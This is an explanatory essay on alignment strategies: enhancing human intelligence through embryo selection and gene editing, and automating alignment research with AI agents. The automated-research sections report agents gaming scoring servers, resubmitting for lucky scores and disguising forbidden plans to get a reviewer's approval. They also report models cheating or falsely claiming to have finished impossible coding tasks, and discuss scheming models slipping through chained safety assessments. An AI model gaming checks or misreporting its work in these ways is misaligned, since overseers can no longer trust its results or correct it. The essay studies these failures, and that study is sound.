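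Present brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, which rules out adding more of the same kind. Connecting two people's brains might take a hundredth as many connections, which present hardware could perhaps provide. But two people can already talk, and he is not sure that a faster link would make them much better at philosophy.

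His other proposals are more speculative. Surgeons might transplant more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into a brain, adding only about 0.1% to its total. Drugs might reactivate the kind of learning that children do, if researchers could find the right signals. He dismisses most familiar aids, including stimulants, brain training and better sleep. These can help people do their best work more often, but don't raise the limit of what they can understand.

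Methods of enhancing adults may not arrive sooner than germline engineering. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, an online essay from 2026, points out that geneticists can learn from billions of living people, whereas researchers trying a new brain treatment have to start from nothing. They would have to develop the treatment, find volunteers, wait months or years for new ways of thinking to emerge, and then measure the change with tests on which people improve with practice. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it makes a person better at mathematics. The author expects these experiments to take decades unless there is an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

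### Waiting for the children to grow up

A child born after germline engineering would take at least 15 to 20 years to contribute anything, and longer to become an experienced researcher. The *FAQ* essay concedes that if AGI arrives within 15 years, the method is "almost totally useless". A baby born from an embryo transferred today would be about six months old in March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

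The technology also has to be developed first. In the discussion below *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a January 2026 essay by Benson-Tilsen, one participant estimated that strong germline engineering could become technically possible in 5 to 10 years with $200 million to $1 billion of funding. If the first children were born between 2031 and 2036, they would turn 25 and could start research between 2056 and 2061. Another participant guessed that the technology alone would take about 50 years, because regulators would want to see a cautiously modified generation grow up healthy before allowing larger changes. The first strongly enhanced researchers would then start work around the end of the century.

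The *FAQ* essay argues for starting anyway. Suppose that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it does, and that enhanced people would make the world safe as soon as they were ready. Having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 would then avert the disaster that would follow if AGI arrived in that decade, which has a probability of 0.95<sup>40</sup> − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 5%. With a 10% chance each year, the benefit falls to about 1%, which the author still considers very valuable.

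These percentages come entirely from futures in which AGI takes more than 40 years. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, the benefit is about 0.01%. The calculation also assumes that enhanced people always succeed, and counts only the gain from finishing a decade early. The essay's author doubts that AGI is close, arguing that today's models mostly copy skills from human data and are poor at forming new concepts. This view is harder to defend now that AI systems carry out research tasks that would take a skilled person days.

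Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement cannot win a race against AI. They want companies to stop frontier AI development first, so that a large number of enhanced researchers can have years or decades to work. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they reject the popular idea that implants could let people compete with superintelligent machines, since an AI could use the same tools thousands of times faster. Enhancement becomes much more attractive under a long halt. The *FAQ* essay notes that if enhanced people are the only way out, having them a year sooner is worth as much as extending the halt by a year.

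### Companies and the law in 2026

The embryo screening that companies sell today is a long way from this plan. Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits that include intelligence (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, 2026). At least one competitor, Herasight, also sells embryo screening. Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) reports that professional organisations have called the promise of smarter and healthier children premature and reckless, while scientists are divided.

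The public may be more willing than the professionals to screen embryos for non-medical traits. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that found 61% of people willing to do so. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. In earlier surveys, only 13% to 28% approved of testing embryos for intelligence, though the questions were different. Wanting to avoid low IQ in one's own child is also different from wanting to produce a genius.

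Embryo editing has advanced in the laboratory, but using it to make babies is still illegal. Tangermann's *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (June 2026) reports that researchers edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* describes work at the University of Cambridge on base editing, which changes single letters of DNA. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) profiles Origin Genomics, a New York startup that wants to show that repairing disease genes in embryos is worth the risk.

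All of this helps intelligence amplification only indirectly. Repairing one faulty gene is a much smaller task than changing hundreds of variants that each slightly affect intelligence. But the *FAQ* essay argues that nearly all the technology for preventing disease could also be used to raise intelligence, so demand for healthy children will pay for most of its development. Progress on making eggs and sperm from stem cells matters more for repeated selection. An older forecast in the encyclopedia entry on iterated embryo selection put the first birth from such cells in 2033. A child born then would turn 25 in 2058.

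### Would smarter people make AI safer?

Enhanced people would be free to choose their own careers, and some would choose to build more powerful AI. Benson-Tilsen has set out the arguments for and against the view that intelligence amplification would make AI more dangerous, and he expects it to reduce the danger on balance.

*HIA and X-risk part 1*, from November 2025, uses a "reversal test" to argue that greater human intelligence would probably reduce the risk from AI. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest one. The paper's more substantial argument is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, for example, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Developers of dangerous AI can also learn from a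 long series of failures, whereas the people trying to make superintelligence safe have to be right the first time. Extra intelligence should therefore help safety work more than it helps the development of dangerous AI.

He adds that smarter AI researchers would more easily see the danger in their own work. Others would also find it harder to dismiss the warnings if a large group of obviously brilliant people all refused to build AGI. And if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, the promise of cures would be a weaker reason to build AGI.

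The January 2026 essay collects the arguments on the other side, not all of which its author believes. Capabilities research can absorb extra talent more easily than alignment research, because experiments quickly show what works and one new method can be combined with many others. Progress in alignment often consists of discovering why an approach can't work, and a newcomer has to understand most of those discoveries before contributing. Regulation would gain least, because it depends mainly on patient explanation, negotiation and time for the public to understand the danger, and a higher IQ wouldn't speed these up much.

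Speeding up AI development and alignment research equally might not help. If AGI is 20 years away and alignment is 40, doubling the pace of both brings AGI in 10 years and alignment in 20, so alignment still comes second. This objection is convincing if AI development continues as it is. It is much weaker during a halt, when enhanced people could work on alignment but could not legally train larger models. They could still think about new AI designs, though, and the essay argues that such theoretical work is the hardest kind to regulate and, in the long run, the most likely to lead to AGI.

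The size of the enhancement also matters. According to the essay, alignment research benefits mainly from a few extremely able people, while capabilities research can also use many people who are only somewhat more able than average. Embryo selection, the method that exists today, would produce people who are only somewhat more able. On this argument, early enhancement might do harm before later enhancement did any good. Critics of emulation have a similar fear that partial emulations would help AI developers first.

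One reader of the January essay raised what may be the most serious objection. By the reader's first estimate, about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 (later estimates in the discussion were lower), and almost none of them work on the risks of AI, even now that the subject is famous. Intelligence may have little to do with recognising which problems matter. If so, amplification would produce more people who are very good at their work but little more likely to choose important problems. A reply called this the "most salient crux" of the disagreement. The objection also suggests a cheaper policy of recruiting some of those millions now. This could be done this year, though it would not satisfy someone who thinks alignment needs people seven standard deviations above average intelligence.

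### The people it would create

In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal for help from scientists, funders and policymakers, Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned". An enhanced person would have an ordinary human brain and ordinary emotions, so others could judge their character in the usual ways. They worry that a small group of enhanced people might seize power, but think the danger is manageable if the group starts out visibly altruistic, becomes smarter only slowly and works in a well-designed institution.

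Those conditions suit adult volunteers but not germline engineering, because an embryo has no record of altruism, and parents, not an institution, would decide what kind of child to have. Benson-Tilsen assumes the technology would have to be open to everyone, since restricting it to people somebody considers good would be impractical and hard to defend. Wide access would also prevent a small elite from keeping the advantages to itself, but it means giving up control over who becomes brilliant and how they use their intelligence.

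Selection for IQ could also change other traits. The Infinitesimal reports that variants associated with higher IQ tend to be associated with autism (a genetic correlation of 0.21) and with lower conscientiousness (−0.25). Choosing one of ten embryos for educational attainment, a trait related to IQ, could multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4. The correlations may be weaker within families, and a score can be designed to hold some other traits constant, but only if those traits have been measured. Ten standard deviations of selection would make any side effect much larger than choosing one of ten embryos would.

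Genetic changes that make people smarter may have drawbacks, because evolution would probably have already spread any simple change that had none. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law and thinks there are ways around it. For example, a brain that burned more energy might have been fatal in a famine but would hardly matter to someone with plenty of food. He accepts that other drawbacks may be harder to predict.

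Philip Ball objects to the whole practice in *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'* (2026). In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026), John Fechtel argues that screening companies pressure parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. Both write about choices parents make for their own families. A programme to produce alignment researchers would add a public purpose, which would increase the pressure on the child.

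The child can't consent to the engineered genes or to the expectations that come with them. Benson-Tilsen replies that no child consents to the genes it gets by chance either, and that germline engineers could also give the child a strong disposition to good health and sanity. That is a reasonable answer about genes, but it doesn't address expectations. He warns in his January essay that parents or governments might enlist enhanced children in their own causes. Saving the world from AI is one of those causes, and a person created to work on it would have to be free to choose another career, such as music.

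## What have AI systems achieved as alignment researchers?

Of the three routes, only automated research already has results. Anthropic ran two experiments in 2026 in which AI agents looked for better ways to train safe models, and both times the agents scored higher than the human researchers they were compared with. Both experiments used tasks where a computer could score every attempt, which is unusual in alignment research.

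### From a 2022 proposal to OpenAI's superalignment team

In 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system just capable and aligned enough to do good alignment research, then using it to help align more capable systems. People might then not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. Leike thought that judging a research idea is often easier than coming up with one, so people could pick the best of a huge number of the system's suggestions. He also recognized that such a system might speed up AI development more than alignment. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) made the proposal company policy that August.

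A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far.

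The team lasted less than a year. Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was dissolving their team and folding it into the company's other research. Four days later, Fortune cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work in reporting that the team had never received the promised computing power. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

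Anthropic and OpenAI are both still pursuing the plan. Leike co-authored Anthropic's first experiment, as did Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune listed among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024. At OpenAI, the plan is now part of the project to build an automated AI researcher. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, describes "iterating with it on the alignment problem" as part of the company's most urgent priority. He also believes that no company has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

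### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic's first experiment, from April 2026, was about weak-to-strong supervision. People train today's models partly by judging their answers, which will become unreliable when a model understands its work better than the judges do. Nobody can yet practise supervising a superintelligence, so researchers use a small model to represent the people and a larger one to represent the superintelligence. The small model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and the larger model learns from those labels. Ideally, the larger model would use what it already knows to do better than the small model instead of copying its mistakes.

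Researchers measure this by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the weak teacher's score, *S* is the strong student's score after learning from that teacher, and *C* is the score the student would get if it learned from correct labels. If the teacher got 60% of answers right and the student got 70%, but would have got 80% with correct labels, the PGR would be 0.5.

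*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, both from Alibaba's Qwen family of open models. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

The team then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same problem. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that returned the PGR for any set of predictions. The team kept the correct labels out of the workspaces. It gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as examining the student's internal workings or giving some examples more weight, and otherwise let the agents choose and run their own experiments. After five days and 800 hours of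 combined work, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

The agents had some advantages. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning old methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The result therefore doesn't show that an hour of an agent's work is worth more than an hour of a person's. But it would take 20 people to do 800 hours of work in five eight-hour days, and they would have cost $120,000 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its second experiment.

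Several of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them (PGR 0.68). Another used the student's internal representations to favour examples whose labels matched those of similar examples (0.75). Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail. They could still understand what the agents had done, and checking it took much less time than inventing it would have. This fits Leike's view that judging ideas is easier than having them, at least when each idea comes with a score.

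Without the vague starting directions, the agents quickly converged on a few similar ideas and ended with a PGR less than three times the human one. More detailed instructions made the results worse. When the team prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed into full experiments, whereas agents left alone first ran a small test of whether an idea could work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was the only meaningful role a human had played in the research.

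### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a set of maths questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to always choose it. On a coding task, the student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, but agents ran the programs to find out. They also worked out which solutions came from the same AI model, and which models were right more often.

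In one trick, agents used the scoring server to find the correct labels for the five examples they were least sure about. They changed their prediction for a single example, resubmitted everything and checked whether the PGR rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

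Agents could submit as often as they liked, so even honest ones were choosing methods by their scores on the test itself, and some of the winning score was probably luck. Limiting submissions only helped when the limit was as strict as around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

A better test is whether the methods work on data the agents hadn't used. The team applied the two best methods from the chat task to maths and coding, adjusting only their settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. So at least one of the methods doesn't rely only on a quirk of the chat data.

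The team also tried one method on a real product, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, and it had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. On Sonnet 4, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the model for its preferences in too simple a way. They tested only one method, so the failure is only weak evidence about the others. But it fits their broader observation that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they had worked with.

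### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

Anthropic's second experiment, from August 2026, was closer to everyday safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known kinds of misbehaviour, all of which already had public benchmarks. Agents tried to train each kind out of a small open model with two to seven billion parameters.

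For each failure, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of existing methods. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper. It had to write the paper before seeing how the method performed, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. A monitoring program, also running on Claude, checked the code against the paper and the rules. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents were not allowed to use test data or have the small model imitate a more capable one.

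The scoring worked much like PGR. For each benchmark, the team calculated what share of the gap the method had closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It then combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would get 30% instead of the ordinary average of 50%, and a method that made no improvement on one benchmark would get zero.

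The results below come from the first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
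| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in a disguised form | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
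| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues took more care than the April team to check that the improvements were real. They kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents. For example, the agents worked on prompt injection with ordinary text tasks, but the hidden test involved a model using software tools. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents used.

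A further test used Petri, a program in which one AI model invents situations that might lead another to misbehave and then grades its behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. When agents worked towards only one benchmark instead of several, their methods didn't carry over to new tests. Using varied benchmarks therefore seems to be an important reason the experiment succeeded.

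The improvements probably made the models worse at following instructions. Scores on a test of this skill fell for all ten models, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is a poor explanation for all ten. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but with 200 questions their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. It could therefore miss a moderate loss that would make a product worse.

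A monitor that read the agents' reasoning and actions found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), less than the April experience might suggest. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. In other attempts, agents built training data to resemble the test, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure. The monitor could miss cheating that an agent didn't reveal in its reasoning, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

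### The agents against 28 researchers

For a human comparison, the team recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and tested them the same way as the agents' methods.

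The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The $4 doesn't include the chips used for training. At the April figure of $22 an hour, which did include them, the five agents would cost about $700.

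This comparison is much less fair to the researchers than it looks, because they submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from each score and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on the model's other abilities and scored above zero. An idea that damaged those abilities slightly too much counted as zero, even though a researcher might have fixed it after seeing one result. On the other four failures, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to overtake the best human idea.

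The agents' score was also the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of three points, the luckiest would score about eight points too high. Comparing averages can also exaggerate the agents' lead over human researchers. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic says Claude's best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers who took part also may not have been the strongest in the field.

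Chen and colleagues accept most of these objections and don't treat the result as a direct contest between agents and human researchers. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find. The experiment supports that division of labour fairly well, but it doesn't show that an agent has better ideas than an experienced researcher who can also run experiments.

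### Did the agents need human ideas?

The team also tested whether people could help by telling the agents where to start. It began 30 new runs with one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully, then try to improve it, and could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

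This may not answer Clark's question about when agents will be able to choose their own research directions, because all the agents had read the same survey of human research. Even those without a human starting idea could take one from the survey, and most did. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a published technique. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard way of training a model to favour one answer over another. When the team removed the survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though it ran each version only once.

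The finding is therefore only that the agents didn't need a researcher to choose which published idea to try first, not that they didn't need human ideas. The April agents didn't begin with a survey, which may explain why varied starting directions mattered in April but not in August. But the August agents were also a newer version of Claude, and nobody has tested which difference was responsible.

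The agents could produce less familiar methods when the team asked for them. In two further runs, an AI judge rejected any proposal that wasn't novel enough. For power seeking, the winning method's novelty score rose from 42 to 66 out of 100 (the human ideas scored 41), and its Petri test result was much better. For sycophancy, novelty also rose but the Petri result got worse. Anthropic suggested after the April experiment that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", a researcher's sense of which ideas will work. The August results are consistent with that, at least for problems where trying an idea takes half an hour.

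### Aligning a stronger model

The August experiment also tried to improve one of Anthropic's own models, which the April method had failed to do. The team gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures together, because fixing one can make another worse.

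The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and reached 65% on the Petri test, where 100% would be perfect behaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, reached 72%. Anthropic says the agent's solution is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure.

That is a big advance on April's half-point gain, but the comparison favours the agent. It was working directly towards a high Petri score, which had been an independent check earlier in the study, whereas Anthropic's normal training also has to deal with problems outside these ten, such as political bias. The early model had also received some training on alignment data beforehand. And the team didn't test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks, which every commercial model goes through.

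The experiment resembles the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which each generation of AI helps align the next. The two models were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The plan calls for a small difference, but this result doesn't show that a model could align one far more capable than itself.

### How much alignment work does AI do?

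These two experiments are the most detailed public tests of automated alignment research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published anything comparable as of December 2026. Anthropic sells the model that did the research, so it has an interest in good results, but it has released its code for others to check. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) later reused the April set-up to study whether one research agent could sway another through the findings it posted, rather than to find better alignment methods. The two agents shared a workspace and were assigned different research directions.

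Companies' figures on everyday use of AI cover all their AI research, and none gives a separate share for alignment. In September 2026, Campbell (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies regularly publish such figures, along with measures of how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power.

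EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that, in one week, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and AI-driven work of all kinds used about 12%. Any AI-driven safety work would fall into both categories, so it can't have used more than 6%. If AI drove the same share of safety work as of everything else, AI-driven safety work would have used about 0.7%.

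According to OpenAI's figures, its research organisation uses agents heavily but under close human direction. By mid-August 2026, the median member was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. But OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, which is a long way from an agent choosing an alignment problem and working on it alone for months.

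### Problems that come with a score

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes between running experiments, working out what alignment should aim for and how to measure it, and making a particular AI system more aligned. He considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. Both of Anthropic's studies were mostly experiments, and the second also made particular models safer. In both, people decided beforehand what counted as success. Before the August experiment, they checked about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand for each benchmark.

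Once a computer could score the answers, the agents could try hundreds of ideas without waiting for a person. This resembles the work Soares considered easy to divide among many people. The agents' approach also depends on fast results. Five agents can test 150 methods in two days if each method takes half an hour to train and not much longer to plan and score. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked for a week, the same 150 tests would take 30 weeks, unless the agents could run more at once.

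Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has built benchmarks for failures that are too rare to measure or that appear only in more capable models. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good tests. It is an open question whether agents would do as well on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

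Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its first experiment partly because solving it might help with such tasks. A method that let a strong model learn reliably from a weaker judge could train agents to assess work that people can't score well. The April methods are not yet dependable enough for this, since the second-best one made results worse when the task changed from chat to code.

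## Can people rely on alignment research done by AI?

To align a system more capable than people, automated researchers would have to work on problems that a computer can't score, and people would have to decide whether to act on the results. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe three ways this could fail. A misaligned AI might sabotage the research. People and AI together might not find a solution. Or the research might contain serious errors that nobody notices, so that a developer releases a dangerous system that it believes is safe.

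Bowkis and colleagues argue that unnoticed errors in the research could ruin the plan even if no AI ever tries to sabotage it. If the search for a solution fails openly, the developer knows and can stop. Sabotage requires an AI with a hidden goal, which developers already look for. Unnoticed errors can happen without any such goal, and developers get no warning of them.

### A chain of safety assessments

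Under the plan for each generation of AI to help align the next, people and many copies of Agent N look for ways to align Agent N+1. They then write an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which helps to assess Agent N+2. People do less of the work each time. The first agent must not be scheming, and each new agent should be only slightly more capable than the last, so that the older agent can align it.

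The assessment has to be right every time. Suppose each one has a 5% chance of passing a model that is scheming. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, if the mistakes were independent. In practice, one mistake would make others more likely, because the scheming model would help to write the next assessment. Even an honest model could pass on errors, so each assessment also has to estimate whether people will be able to judge the new model's research.

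### Tasks without a clear answer

Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction from Jan Leike between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have a clear test of success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. People may still judge a fuzzy task well. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could define exactly what a bus looks like. The dangerous tasks are the hard-to-supervise ones, which people tend to misjudge. Deciding what a body of research implies is often hard to supervise. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, despite having little evidence for it, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 made them abandon the idea.

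Physicists recovered because they could keep testing their theories. The decisive test of an AI's alignment would be to give it a real opportunity to do serious harm, which nobody can safely do with a powerful system. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as testing a model's honesty, studying weaker models trained to misbehave, or looking for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how well a good result on a proxy predicts what a more capable model will do. Capabilities researchers have an easier time because they can usually train a model, run a benchmark and try again.

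Even research tasks that look well defined involve judgement calls. An agent that searches for ways to make a model misbehave has to choose which behaviours to look for, how realistic to make the test and how to interpret an ambiguous response. People currently make the most important of these judgements and choose how to measure success. Agents might later invent the measures themselves, and a flaw in one would then affect every study that used it.

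### Why reviewers might miss an AI's mistakes

Human research contains errors too, and human reviewers miss some of them. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch, partly because developers train AI on human approval, which removes only the mistakes people notice.

Training an agent on the mistakes reviewers catch could make it seem to improve much more than it has. Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious mistakes, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 100 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. The reviewers find 100 mistakes and miss 100. Suppose training then removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, leaving 10 obvious mistakes and 90 subtle ones. In the next round, reviewers find only 18 mistakes, so the agent seems more than five times as reliable, but the number they miss has fallen only from 100 to 82.

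AI also makes mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. An agent might save a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model taking it. This is easy to fix once someone notices, but models can pick up much subtler clues in places a reviewer would never check. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to rush. And a method for aligning superintelligence might depend on concepts that people can't understand, in which case more careful reviewing wouldn't help.

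Current models already misreport their work, especially when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so these figures are good evidence that models produce misleading work when they can't do a task, but not that reviewers miss it.

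### Ten studies with one blind spot

Copies of a model have the same weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. This matters when people combine many studies into one assessment. Suppose ten studies look for a flaw in Agent N+1, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million. If the studies all miss it in the same cases, the chance is still 20%, the same as for one study.

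The table's last column applies to someone who initially thought the flaw was 50% likely and knows that the studies never report a flaw that isn't there.

| Relation between the ten studies | Chance that all ten miss a real flaw | Chance that the flaw exists after ten clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 5% chance that they share one blind spot, otherwise independent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
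| Certain to share one blind spot | 1 in 5 | 1 in 6 |

The middle row is the most realistic, because people often won't know whether the studies share a blind spot. Even a 5% chance of a shared blind spot makes a missed flaw about 100,000 times as likely as with independent studies. Someone could therefore find no errors in ten sound papers and still be far too confident.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Shared errors can come from the agents that wrote the papers, from biases that human reviewers have in common, or from methods that a whole field may use. The pattern of shared errors can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once. People could ask an agent to pick out the few most important studies, which would be easier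 to combine, but they would then have to trust the agent's choice.

*SLMJury* (2026) measured shared errors in a much simpler setting, in which small language models judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model. If three judges of that accuracy made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. Two of the three models in the best jury came from the same family, so a more varied jury might do better. But *SLMJury* notes that picking models whose errors differ requires knowing which questions each one gets wrong, which is unknown when the jury is in use.

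Bowkis and colleagues think it may help to use safety engineers' methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These methods would work best for connections that people already suspect, such as two papers that use the same technique.

### Plausible but worthless answers

Leike's plan assumes that judging research is easier than producing it, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth expects this assumption to fail where it matters most. His essay *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) argues that the typical path to disaster is "slop, not scheming". Slop is AI output that looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem.

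In Wentworth's scenario, a company's alignment team asks a roughly human-level AI how to align superintelligence and gets a plausible answer. The team has only worked on weaker systems and can't test the answer without building a superintelligence, so it accepts the answer and the company goes ahead with building one. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal might make things worse, because it is easier to find arguments that will convince these researchers than to solve the problem. Proof that the AI wasn't scheming wouldn't help either, since an honest AI can be wrong.

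Wentworth thinks that adding more generations between today's AI and superintelligence doesn't remove the difficulty, because each generation would have to solve the next one's alignment problem, which requires much more than behaving well itself. His argument is a scenario, though, and he doesn't measure how often experts would be fooled by a bad answer. It is most convincing when applied to a team that is in a hurry and has one favourite idea.

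*Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a response to Wentworth, finds this path plausible and concludes that alignment and capabilities researchers share an interest in preventing it. Companies can't sell much research that only looks good. But preventing slop would also make AI better at capabilities research.

### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because his automated researcher would only have to match the best human experts, and people already have ways of judging experts. They can examine the output, for example by checking a string theory textbook page by page, or the process that produced it, for example by asking whether the professors who wrote the book are competent and honest. Usually they do some of both.

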